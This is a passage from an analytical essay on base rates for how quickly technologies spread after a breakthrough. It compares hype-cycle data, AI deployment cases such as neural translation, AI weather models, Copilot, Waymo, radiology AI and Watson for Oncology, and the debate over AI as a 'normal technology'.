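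Mullany concluded that the median technology does not follow Gartner's hype cycle. He thinks people believe it does because they remember past predictions as more accurate than they were and recall successes more easily than failures. Most of the important technologies after 2000 were also missing from Gartner's charts early in their adoption. The smartphone, for example, first appeared in 2006, when Gartner placed it in the recovery that follows a period of disappointment, though no earlier chart had shown that disappointment.

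In August 2024, The Economist's Free exchange column *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's placements and its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide adoption. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten do not recover. Web3 (a proposed version of the internet based on blockchains), carbon nanotubes and 3D printers for the home all generated excitement but have not yet become as common as their promoters expected.

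*The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for evidence that technologies pass through a peak of expectations, then disappointment and recovery, because firms use the chart to plan their marketing. Academic studies of this kind have found the pattern inconsistent at best. It is difficult to test partly because expectations are hard to measure. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, quoted in the Economist column, calls the underlying data "vibe-based".

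One fifth is the share of technologies that succeed *after a boom and a bust*. The total share that succeed is higher because it also includes technologies such as cloud computing, solar power and social media, which, according to the column, became widely used without a bust.

The column's two estimates can still set rough limits on the success rate. If 20% of all technologies complete the cycle by falling into the trough and recovering, and 40% of those that fall recover, then about 50% of all technologies fall (0.20 ÷ 0.40), including 30% that do not recover. The other 50% never have a clear bust. The total success rate would be between 20%, if none of that second group spread, and 70%, if all of them do.

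This range of 20% to 70% assumes that both estimates describe the same set of technologies, which the column does not state. It also depends on which technologies Gartner includes. Gartner (2025) distils its list of emerging technologies from about 2,000 that it profiles each year. This leaves out most obscure failures, which raises the success rate, but also some successes that nobody noticed early, which lowers it. A list of technologies that looked exciting at the time is at least the right kind of list for forecasting after a capability jump, since the jump has attracted attention too.

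The column itself shows that a trough is weak evidence about timing. It appeared when the share of American firms using AI to produce goods or services had slipped from 5.4% to 5.1%, and it suggested "easy come, easy go" as a better guide to technology than the hype cycle. Thirteen months later, the Census Bureau's figure for the same question was 10%. One case does not make the base rate wrong, but a fall of 0.3 percentage points was poor evidence that AI was among the technologies that fail.

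### How leaving out failures inflates the base rate

Gross and colleagues chose only technologies that had succeeded in at least some markets, partly because those have the best data. Their study can therefore show how long success takes, but not how likely it is. A forecaster who also uses it to estimate the chance of success will be too optimistic.

Suppose that 45 of 100 technologies that looked promising when they were new eventually spread widely, which is the middle of the 20% to 70% range, and that 8 of those 45 reach 20% of their users within five years of going on sale. The right base rate of rapid spread for a forecast made on launch day, when nobody knows which 45 will succeed, is 8 out of 100, or 8%. Studying only the successes would give 8 out of 45, or 18%.

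Counting only successes overstates the base rate by a factor of one divided by the share of promising technologies that spread, which here is 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2. The overestimate is larger for types of technology that spread less often. The factor is 5 if 20% spread and about 1.4 if 70% do.

Incomplete records of failures cause the same error, though a smaller one. Suppose a researcher finds records of all 45 successes but only 15 of the 55 failures. The base rate then appears to be 8 out of 60, or 13%. Adding a few famous failures to a list of successes therefore corrects only part of the error.

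### A range for technologies outside AI

A forecaster needs to replace the invented share of fast successes with a base rate drawn from evidence. Only 1 of the 13 technologies in Gross and colleagues' sample (8%), the gas turbine, reached 20% within five years of its launch. That rate is probably too low for consumer products used by one person at a time, since counting second cars and second televisions pushes back the date of wide use. The personal computer and the internet each reached about 20% of Americans within three years of their mass-market launch. Adding them makes 3 out of 15, or 20%, but that is probably too high because people cite those two examples for their speed. A range of 5% to 30% allows for both problems.

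| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a promising technology ever spreads widely | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| Chance that it does so within five years of launch, if it spreads | 5% | 17.5% | 30% |
| Chance of rapid deployment | 1% | 8% | 21% |

The two estimates are unlikely to both be at the same extreme. If they are independent and every value within each range is equally likely, about four fifths of the possible results lie between 3% and 15%. A defensible base rate for rapid deployment outside AI is therefore 3% to 15%, or 8% as a single figure.

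These numbers count from the day a product goes on sale, not from the capability jump. That difference decided the result for most of the 13 technologies, each of which took at least five years to reach the market. It matters less for AI, because the delays between a jump and general release in 2026 were mostly weeks long. For an ability that still needs years of engineering before anyone can buy it, such as a robot that cleans houses, the forecaster should start with a probability much closer to zero.

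The range has weaknesses that further calculation can't fix. The estimate of how often technologies succeed is based on computing and other emerging technologies, while the estimate of how fast they spread is based mainly on energy equipment and household goods. Gartner's list has no deadline, so some technologies that count as failures under The Economist's method may still recover. The 20% threshold refers to peak stock in one study and to people in another.

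The choice of reference class could change the answer more than any of these. A forecaster might argue that only digital products are comparable with AI, and that half of the successful ones spread within five years. With the same 45% chance of success, the base rate would then be about 22%. Using a faster class is reasonable, but the forecaster would also need to count the digital products that failed, including forgotten ones.

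The ten jumps are a better starting point than consumer adoption when a single organisation can decide on its own to use a new ability. An army or a large company with an urgent need does not have to wait for millions of separate decisions. Four of the ten jumps were in routine service within five years, so about 40% is a reasonable, though very rough, starting probability for a question such as "Will at least one major navy routinely use this system by 2031?" That figure would be several times too high for a question about whether a fifth of all lawyers will routinely use a system.

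## What followed earlier breakthroughs in AI

The base rate of 3% to 15% comes from technologies outside AI. Some celebrated AI results since the mid-2000s reached users within weeks, while others took more than a decade or never reached them.

The nine cases below were selected because newspapers or leading researchers widely called them breakthroughs at the time. This criterion includes results that later disappointed, which a list of successful products would leave out. The press reception of Google's new translation system is typical. Android Authority's *Google Translate now interprets Chinese-to-English with near human-level accuracy* (2016) appeared the day after Google announced the system.

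Each case is coded for the date of the result, the first product, whether use was wide within five years, and what determined the pace. "Wide" means about 20% of potential users, as elsewhere. Where there is no good count of users, it means routine use by the people the ability was meant for, which is the looser test used for the ten sudden jumps.

### Translation

Google Translate, launched in 2006, at first worked by matching short phrases against a huge collection of translated texts and joining the results. Neural machine translation instead trains one large network to translate whole sentences. Le and Schuster (2016) announced Google's neural system on 27 September in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* and claimed the largest gains in quality so far.

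Google released the product on the same day. VentureBeat reported that Google had already moved every Chinese-to-English translation on its website and apps, about 18 million a day, to the new system. In November, the company extended the system to eight language pairs, which made up more than 35% of all queries, according to Google's *Found in translation*.

Neural translation passed 20% of use in about seven weeks, but users didn't have to choose it. Google made the decision for all of them, and they typed into the same box as before and got a better answer. There was no slow start while buyers weighed the cost or heard about the system from one another. A new ability that fits inside a popular product can spread this way whenever the product's owner chooses.

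This starting date makes deployment look somewhat faster than it was. Researchers at Google and the University of Montreal had already published the basic method in 2014, and Google then needed about two years of engineering to make it good enough and fast enough for millions of requests. Deployment still counts as rapid when measured from those papers.

### Weather forecasting

A conventional weather forecast solves the equations of atmospheric motion on a supercomputer. A machine-learned model instead learns from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over the next few hours, then feeds each prediction back in to get the next. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) lists several such systems that matched or beat the physics-based forecasts. Three of them, Nvidia's FourCastNet, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, first appeared as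 research papers in 2022.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to the weather services of more than thirty countries, built its own version, the AIFS. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) dates the start of its trial runs to October 2023. The centre ran the model four times a day and made the results public. ECMWF (2025) put the AIFS into regular service on 25 February 2025, after sixteen months of trials. It reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and said the AIFS used about a thousand times less energy to make a forecast.

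AI weather models went from research in late 2022 to regular service at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in a little over two years, which is very fast for an institution whose mistakes can lead to deaths. The centre could move this quickly because forecasts are easy to check and because it did not have to give up its existing system. It can compare each forecast with the actual weather a few days later, and it has decades of records for testing. Its AI model, the AIFS, runs beside the physics-based system, which may still catch a storm that the AIFS misses.

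The AIFS could not yet run without traditional forecasting. According to ECMWF, it learns from data that traditional forecasting produced, and each forecast starts from the physics-based system's estimate of the current weather.

The first version also tended to smooth out sharp features of the weather, because a model trained to keep its average error small does best by avoiding bold predictions. Its accuracy scores did not show this weakness. It also gave a single forecast, while many users want to know how likely a storm is. In July 2025 ECMWF added a version that makes 51 slightly different forecasts at a time (ECMWF, 2025). It has since introduced a second generation of the AIFS and says it has stopped publishing charts from the outside research models.

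It is harder to say how widely people use the forecasts. ECMWF sent out 130 gigabytes of AIFS data on the first full day, but a weather service can receive a forecast without relying on it. The case passes the test of routine service, but it is unknown whether it passes the 20% test.

### Code generation

In July 2021 OpenAI published a paper on Codex, a language model trained on public computer code. On a set of short programming problems, Codex solved 28.8% at the first attempt, while the general-purpose model GPT-3 solved none. Codex solved 70.2% when it had a hundred attempts at each problem and only one had to pass the tests. A few days before the paper came out, GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share their work, had released a preview of Copilot, a product based on Codex that suggests the next lines while a programmer types. GitHub put Copilot on general sale in June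 2022.

Use became widespread within two years. About 44% of respondents to the 2023 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, already used AI tools in their work. In the site's 2025 survey of about 26,000 people, some 51% of professional developers used AI tools every day and about 81% used them at least occasionally, according to an October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). People who visit such a site may be keener on new tools than other programmers, but that bias would have to be very large to bring the figure below 20%.

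Programmers adopted these tools without trusting them much. In the 2025 survey, 47% said they were somewhat or highly mistrustful of AI tools. Programmers can run the code to see whether it works, so they do not need to trust the tool that wrote it. Copilot was also easy to adopt because it worked inside editors they already used, and individuals could subscribe without waiting for a purchasing department.

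A second jump was coding agents, which plan, write and test code changes with little supervision. Most developers in the 2025 survey did not use them. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimated that adoption on GitHub had reached 22% to 29% by 21 February 2026, based on the traces agents leave in files and in the record of changes. That was about a year after the main AI companies began releasing such agents.

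The two figures are hard to compare. A project can count as an adopter if just one of its contributors uses an agent, so the share of projects may be higher than the share of programmers. But *Agentic Much?* suggests its estimates are probably too low, and some agents leave no trace. Either way, the agents spread at least as fast as Copilot had, and their users had already learned to work with AI. The study names stronger models as one cause.

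### Driverless cars

DARPA, the American military's research agency, held races for driverless vehicles in the desert. In 2004 the best entry went about seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and a car from Stanford won. In November 2007 six vehicles finished a harder race on a disused air base, where they had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars. Many people concluded that the main problem was solved.

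Google began its own self-driving car project in 2009 and hired several of the engineers from the races. The project became Waymo, which started charging for rides near Phoenix in December 2018, mostly with an employee in the driver's seat. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020, nearly thirteen years after the 2007 race.

By late 2026 Waymo's robotaxi service was substantial but still tiny nationally. InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* reports more than 500,000 paid driverless trips a week. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, counts 15 American cities with the service. In June Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, which gives a rough idea of the size of its fleet. That is fewer than two for every 100,000 of the 258 million household vehicles Americans had in 2014.

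Deployment can look quite different within one city. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports more than 1,000 Waymo cars in Los Angeles. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes an analysis by the data firm Gridwise, which found that ride-hailing drivers there have been working and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, though other causes could have contributed. Even so, forecasts about "driverless cars in America" and "driverless taxis in Los Angeles" would need very different probabilities.

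Deployment has also gone backwards. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025 and stopped in May 2026, after its cars had driven into construction zones. Freeway rides resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from every freeway in the state. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes the two recent incidents the department cited. In one, three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101. In the other, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

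Construction zones show why the races were such a poor guide. The 2007 course lasted a few hours, and a car that drives perfectly for a few hours may still fail in a situation that comes up once a month. Serious accidents are rarer still. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles. As a rule of thumb, a fleet has to drive about three times the average distance between deaths, or roughly 250 million miles, without causing a death before its operator can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as other traffic. The *Los Angeles Times* found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, though accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew.

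### Radiology

Hinton made his prediction about radiologists at a conference in Toronto in 2016. In the fuller wording given by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), he said AI would do the job better than people within five years "or 10 at most". The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, two other leading AI researchers, were on stage with Hinton and did not object. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction about what AI would be able to do from his advice to stop training radiologists.

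The ten years ended in late 2026, and radiologists are doing well. Their average salary in the United States was $571,000 in 2025. Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, reported that they were still in high demand and that AI had been more of a help than a threat at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the clinic's main site has 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. It also cites a forecast that the national supply of radiologists will grow by 26% over thirty years. That is less than 1% a year, but salaries and hiring are better evidence of demand than a supply forecast.

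AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton now says he spoke too broadly, meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but right about the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together.

Many products became available, so supply did not limit deployment. In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first system of this kind, which measured the heart in scans. By 2025 the agency had authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled medical devices, about three quarters for radiology. Most do one narrow task, such as flagging a possible bleed in the brain so that a doctor looks at that scan first.

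Radiology is a slow case if the forecast was that AI would replace radiologists, which it has hardly begun to do, but perhaps not if the forecast was that AI would assist them. In a 2020 survey by the American College of Radiology, about 30% of respondents said they used AI in their practice. Its use as an aid may therefore have passed the 20% mark within four years, though keen users may have been more likely to respond.

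Figures for hospitals as a whole are lower. *Patterns of Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Hospitals* (Goldfarb, He and Teodoridis, 2025) reports that 27% of American hospitals in a survey used AI for operations, 14% had staff with AI skills according to employment records, and 8% had researchers who published on AI. None of these figures shows how many hospitals let AI read scans. The share of American physicians who had used AI in some way rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, but PBS notes that most of this use was for administration or other low-risk support.

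### Watson in medicine

In February 2011, IBM's question-answering system Watson beat the two most successful contestants in the history of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* IBM announced almost immediately that it would apply Watson to medicine next. It signed up leading cancer hospitals, then released its first commercial medical products in 2013.

Choosing a cancer treatment turned out to have little in common with answering *Jeopardy!* clues. A clue is a single sentence with one correct answer that somebody already knows, while a patient's record is long, full of abbreviations and often incomplete, and good doctors may disagree about the treatment. Watson for Oncology, the best-known product, was trained largely on cases that doctors at one New York hospital had made up, so its advice reflected that hospital's preferences.

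Watson was also difficult to evaluate. Hospitals mostly checked how often it agreed with their own doctors, which taught the doctors nothing new when it agreed and could not show who was right when it didn't. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations.

The most expensive failure was at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, which spent about $62 million on a Watson project before shelving it. During the project, the hospital switched to a new patient records system that Watson did not work with. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson health business to an investment firm. A few hundred hospitals, many of them in Asia, had tried the oncology product, but it never came near reaching 20% of the world's cancer doctors.

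### Three more cases and the full coding

The other three cases are speech recognition, protein structure prediction and the game of Go. In 2012 researchers from several laboratories reported that deep neural networks recognised speech with far fewer mistakes than earlier methods, and Google put one into Android phones the same year. In November 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins so accurately that the organisers of the field's main contest considered the problem largely solved. DeepMind opened a free database of predictions the next summer and said a year later that more than 500,000 researchers had used it.

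| Case | Result | First product | Wide use within five years? | What decided the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural translation | 2016 | 2016 | Yes, over 35% of Google Translate queries in about seven weeks | Google could replace the old system by itself |
| Speech recognition | 2012 | 2012 | Yes, nearly half of American adults used voice assistants by 2017 | Phones already had microphones and voice search |
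| Code generation | 2021 | 2021 | Yes, about 44% of surveyed programmers by 2023 | Worked inside existing editors; programmers could test the output |
| Protein structure | 2020 | 2021 | Probably, though nobody has counted the potential users | Free, and answered a question biologists already had |
| Weather forecasting | 2022 | 2025 | In routine service; share of users unknown | One centre could test it beside the old system |
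| Radiology | 2016 | 2017 | As an aid, probably; as a replacement, no | Narrow products; doctors do much besides reading images |
| Driverless cars | 2005, 2007 | 2018 | No | Rare but dangerous situations |
| Watson in medicine | 2011 | 2013 | No | Messy records and no agreed right answers |
| Go | 2016 | None | No | Nobody needed the work done |

The Go result was perhaps the most famous of the nine. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one, years before most experts had expected a computer to do so. Yet there was almost nothing to deploy, because people play Go for enjoyment and don't want a machine to play for them. Professionals began training with similar programs within a few years, but they are a very small group.

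A forecaster could have seen this on the day of the match by asking who would pay for the ability. The methods behind AlphaGo were more useful than the program, and some commentators confused the two. *Android Authority* wrote that the software that had beaten Lee was now beginning to power Google Translate. Google had used some of the same chips and programming tools for AlphaGo and Translate, but AlphaGo could not translate text. Forecasting the use of the methods is a separate question that involves a different product and different users.

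### Published estimates of the lag

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that most programmers began using coding assistants routinely between one and four years after the tools came out. It also estimates that medical systems that match human accuracy in research often need three to five more years before widespread deployment, because they require regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training. For autonomous vehicles, the report cites an expert forecast that deployment will still be limited in 2030.

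The evidence for both lags is weaker than their precise wording suggests. The coding estimate comes from *A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants* (Liang, Yang and Myers, 2023), which studied how usable the tools are, not how fast they spread. The paper appeared less than two years after Copilot's first preview, so it could not have tracked that product for four years. The four-year figure makes sense only if the count starts with earlier, weaker tools.

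The medical estimate comes from a 2022 Brookings Institution article by Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis, published before ChatGPT's release, on why health care was slow to adopt AI. The article gives reasons for the delay but does not measure how long a set of products took to go from laboratory accuracy to wide use.

The cases here give some independent support for both estimates. Code generation went from Codex to wide use in about two years, within the estimated one to four. Radiology took about four years to go from Hinton's prediction to use by 30% of surveyed radiologists, which fits the estimate of three to five, though the products of 2020 fell far short of doing everything a radiologist does. Watson fits neither range because it never reached wide use. Like the times in Gross and colleagues' study, both estimates cover only how long deployment takes when it succeeds, so a forecaster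 still has to multiply by the chance of success.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about whether such gaps will narrow quickly or persist. The estimates are best treated as informed guesses about two fields and should not be applied to others, such as law or teaching.

### What the fast cases had in common

Five features could explain why some of these results spread faster than others. The comparison excludes Go because there was nothing to deploy.

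| Case | Cost of an error | Checking the output | Existing distribution | Outside approval needed | What it replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural translation | Usually low | Hard for the reader | Yes | No | A component |
| Speech recognition | Low | Easy | Yes | No | A component |
| Code generation | Varies | Fairly easy, with tests | Yes | No | Part of a worker's task |
| Protein structure | Fairly low | Slow, by experiment | Partly | No | An early step in research |
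| Weather forecasting | High, but the old forecast remains | Easy, within days | Yes | No | Nothing; it runs beside the old system |
| Radiology | High | Slow | Partly | Yes | Part of a worker's task |
| Driverless cars | High | Very slow | No | Yes | A worker |
| Watson in medicine | High | Hard | No | Mostly no | Nothing; it gave extra advice |

Existing distribution is the factor that best fits the outcomes. In every clearly fast case, the new ability reached people through something they already used, such as a website, a phone or an editor. Distribution alone was not enough for driverless cars, however, because an app can bring in customers immediately but someone still has to build the cars and get permission to run them. Waymo offers rides in Austin and Atlanta through Uber, which millions of people have on their phones. It plans to end that arrangement in 2028, partly because customers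 who want a driverless car often get a human driver when no Waymo is nearby.

Deployment also tended to be slower where errors could do more harm, with weather forecasting as the main exception. A missed cyclone can be as deadly as a missed tumour, but ECMWF could keep its old forecast running alongside the new one, whereas a driverless taxi has no driver as a backup. The speed of deployment seems to depend on how much harm an error would do if nothing else caught it. A forecaster can therefore check whether the first users are able to run the new system beside the old one for a while.

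Ease of checking only partly explains how quickly earlier AI breakthroughs were deployed. It helps explain the adoption of AI for code and weather forecasting, but not for translation, because most people who use machine translation cannot read the original. They accepted the risk of errors, probably because a bad translation of a menu or a web page does little harm. Checking seems to matter mainly when errors would do serious harm.

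The record on regulation is mixed. California's order shows that a regulator can halt part of a service overnight, and none of the fast cases needed anyone's approval. But Watson for Oncology failed even though it did not have to wait for FDA clearance, and the FDA has authorised hundreds of radiology products that many hospitals have not bought. A forecaster should expect delay in a field that requires approval, but should not assume rapid deployment in one that doesn't, because other obstacles may remain.

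Whether a product replaces a component or a worker seems to matter for how quickly it spreads, which fits Gross and colleagues' finding that replacement products usually spread sooner than novel ones. No product that spread quickly removed a worker at the start. But only one case, driverless cars, involved a product that did someone's whole job, so the pattern for workers rests on one example. Watson is an exception, since it replaced nobody and still failed. An ability can also change category over time, as code generation did when it went from a better autocomplete to agents that do whole tasks.

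### How little nine cases can prove

On a reasonable reading, four of the nine cases reached wide use within five years: neural translation, speech recognition, code generation and protein structure prediction. Including weather forecasting and radiology, for which the evidence is less clear, makes six. The success rate is therefore between 44% and 67%, several times the base rate outside AI. If the nine cases were a random sample, four successes would be compatible with a true rate as low as 19%, and six with a rate as high as 88%.

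This sample is biased because people remember the AI results that led to something, or that failed as spectacularly as Watson did. Other results that made headlines are easy to forget, such as the programs that beat professionals at poker in 2017 and at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, or the robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube the same year. Counting those three as failures lowers the success rate to between 33% and 50%. If the sample omits eighteen such results, four successes would be only 15% of the total, the top of the range for other technologies. That would be about one forgotten breakthrough a year over some twenty years, which is quite possible.

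The cases are also less independent than they look. Google or its sister companies produced the translation system, AlphaGo, AlphaFold, Waymo and one of the early weather models, and they helped bring the new speech recognition to phones. A company with billions of users can distribute a new ability far more easily than a start-up or a university. Most of the fast cases date from after 2012 and draw on the same advances in neural networks, while the slow ones include the two oldest. Perhaps AI has become easier to deploy over time, and the features in the table had less effect on the speed of deployment than they seem to.

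The cases also cannot show which feature matters most, because the favourable features occurred together. Speech recognition had errors that did little harm, output that was easy to check, existing distribution and no regulator. Driverless cars were the opposite in every respect. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, and eight cases cover only a few of those. Hindsight may also have affected the coding. Anyone who knows that Watson failed will readily notice that its advice was hard to check, but might have called the same advice "easy to compare with a doctor's opinion" if Watson had succeeded.

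Researchers could build a better reference class cheaply. Instead of choosing cases from memory, they would take every AI result that one newspaper called a breakthrough between, say, 2010 and 2020. One group would rate the five features using only what reporters knew at the time, and another would record what happened over the next five years. Forty or fifty cases might be enough to tell whether distribution or the consequences of errors better explains the speed of deployment.

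## Whether AI must spread as slowly as earlier technologies

Nine breakthroughs are too few to show whether AI spreads faster than other technologies, so forecasters also look at why electricity and computers spread slowly. If the same causes will slow AI just as much, a forecast about a new ability should start from the base rate for other technologies, 3% to 15%. If AI can remove some of those causes, the forecast should start higher.

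Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for a long lag. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. Some years earlier, Matthew Barnett, who later worked at Epoch AI, had similarly argued that most technologies take decades to have a wide effect after they are first developed, that people were overestimating how general AI was, and that regulation would slow AI as it had slowed nuclear energy.

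Transforming the economy is a much higher standard than adoption by 20% of potential users. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that many people have tried generative AI and object only that most of them use it rarely. A forecaster could agree with their whole argument and still expect a fifth of lawyers to try a new tool within five years. The argument matters most for uses that require a firm to reorganise.

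### Why the lag could be long

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better method has no value until someone turns it into a product that people use. They accept that general models make this much easier for translation and games, but not for work in which mistakes have serious consequences and developers cannot simulate the conditions. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improved through practice, but safety limited how much their developers could expand each round of practice on real roads.

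Narayanan and Kapoor add that a product contains much more than a model. For example, the software around a social media recommendation system can have about a million lines of code. This example is somewhat weaker now than when they wrote, because AI writes most of the new code at some companies, but someone still has to decide what the software should do.

Their next premise is that complements change only as fast as organisations do. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is tacit, meaning staff have never written it down. A model cannot learn from public text how a particular insurer handles an awkward claim. The developer or the customer has to find this out inside the firm, and may have to start again at the next one, because firms guard their data and privacy law often requires them to.

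### The electric factory

The usual evidence for this premise is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David analysed in 1990. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. A typical factory then had one large steam engine that turned a long shaft near the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor but kept the shaft, the belts and the layout of the machines, and they gained little.

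The large gains came after engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Machines no longer had to stand where the shaft could reach them, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work and build production lines. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, firms also had to change how they controlled production, whom they hired and how they trained workers. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so each industry had to experiment. The benefits took nearly forty years to appear in productivity statistics.

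Firms adopting AI face a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI often speeds up steps that were not bottlenecks, because earlier software had already made them efficient. A firm that adds a chatbot without changing its procedure is in much the same position as an owner who replaced the steam engine but kept the shaft.

However, the comparison is a weak guide to the length of the lag. During those forty years, power companies had to build stations and lines, electricity had to get cheaper, and factory owners had working steam engines and buildings that they did not want to scrap. Office workers already have the computers and connections they need to use AI. The forty years therefore include delays that mostly do not apply to AI, and only the time spent on reorganisation is a fair comparison.

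An AI system can at least draft a new factory procedure and write the software to support it, while an electric motor could not help anyone redesign a factory. The economist Tyler Cowen takes a middle position in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*. He says electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread and expects AI to be faster, but adds that new technologies usually take longer than even the most sophisticated observers expect.

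### Costly mistakes and outside limits

Customers demand reliability and governments regulate when mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor base this premise partly on a list of about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk. Most of these systems still use simple formulas that statisticians developed decades ago. Few use more complex machine learning, and none use the kind of neural network behind chatbots.

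The list is good evidence that AI has spread slowly in these fields, but weaker evidence about why. Complex methods may predict people's lives only slightly better than simple ones, so that officials have little to gain from switching. If a capability jump produced a large improvement, AI might spread faster than this record suggests.

A risky profession also contains many safe tasks, such as transcribing a doctor's dictated notes. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors used AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That figure fits the premise that AI spreads slowly in risky work, but the premise does not justify forecasting slow adoption for everything doctors do.

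The last premise matters most to a forecaster who has just seen a capability jump. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that many limits on AI lie outside the systems themselves, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is obvious. The institutions responsible would not replace it just because better software became available. Some knowledge also requires experiments on people, such as drug trials, and society limits how fast those can go. It follows that news of a better model should hardly change a forecast of AI's economic effects. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, writing that neither disappointment with GPT-5 nor a breakthrough the next day should make anyone more or less sympathetic to their view.

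The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that AI's impacts may arrive gradually "at first", but argues that this does not show that AI is continuous with past technologies or will always behave like them. This argument is logically sound, but forecasters can still use earlier technologies as a starting point if they are willing to revise it when AI does something those technologies could not.

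Leicht argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that faster deployment creates more economic and social friction, which then slows further development. If he is right, a very fast start would be a reason to expect resistance later. That resistance could take years to have an effect, though, and a technology could pass 20% adoption before then.

### Why AI could spread faster

AI may spread faster than earlier technologies because it is easier to distribute. Electricity needed new wires, but a developer can send a new AI ability overnight to everyone who already uses its product, as Google did with neural translation. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* replies that having access to an ability doesn't mean people will use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day.

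Later events partly support the other side. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a feature that chose automatically when to use such a model, and use rose dramatically. People had not known about the option or had not bothered with it, and OpenAI removed that obstacle by changing its own product. It could do this because users had nothing to reorganise, unlike a hospital adopting a new way of treating patients.

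The same guide criticises a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A year later, it says, the figure had only doubled, which suggests that the first users were largely just curious. But the number of users later quadrupled, so the early slowdown did not mean that growth had ended, and two months of data were too little to forecast adoption.

Instant access gives AI users no time to practise before each new ability arrives. People who got the internet in the 1990s had often practised for years at work or at a friend's house while they waited for computers to become affordable. Narayanan and Kapoor think that removing the wait has probably made diffusion slightly faster, though it feels dramatically faster because people must keep deciding whether to use something new.

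### Whether competition forces firms to adopt

A cautious firm may not be able to choose how fast it adopts AI. Second Thoughts suggests that start-ups, countries with few rules, or companies that ignore the rules could adopt AI first and then take business from everyone else, as Uber did with taxis. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses an analysis in which Citadel Securities, a trading firm, argues that an AI able to improve itself would not make companies adopt it at an ever faster rate. One possible answer is that an economy can adopt AI without any existing firm changing, if new firms replace the old ones.

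Replacing older firms with new ones built around AI also takes time. If the new firms started with 1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would pass 20% in a little over four years. If their share grew by half each year, they would need more than seven. Replacement alone can therefore produce rapid deployment only if the new firms grow extremely fast, although the fear of losing customers may persuade older firms to adopt AI sooner.

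Narayanan and Kapoor answer that competition can reward caution. They point to driverless cars, where Waymo had a strong safety culture and the best safety record, and came out ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence to operate and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. These cases fit their claim, but they involve only a few companies in an industry where crashes make the news. Customers would be much less likely to notice if an insurer's AI rejected valid claims.

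In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor acknowledge that competition can lead firms to neglect safety, as steamboat operators, mines and meatpackers did until regulators made them bear the cost. They also concede that if a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, most of the benefit disappears, so the person either starts approving decisions without checking them or the firm loses to a less careful rival. They prefer audits, automatic monitoring and systems that shut down safely when something goes wrong. These measures would let firms adopt AI faster than case-by-case approval would, so good safety engineering could shorten the lag between a capability jump and deployment.

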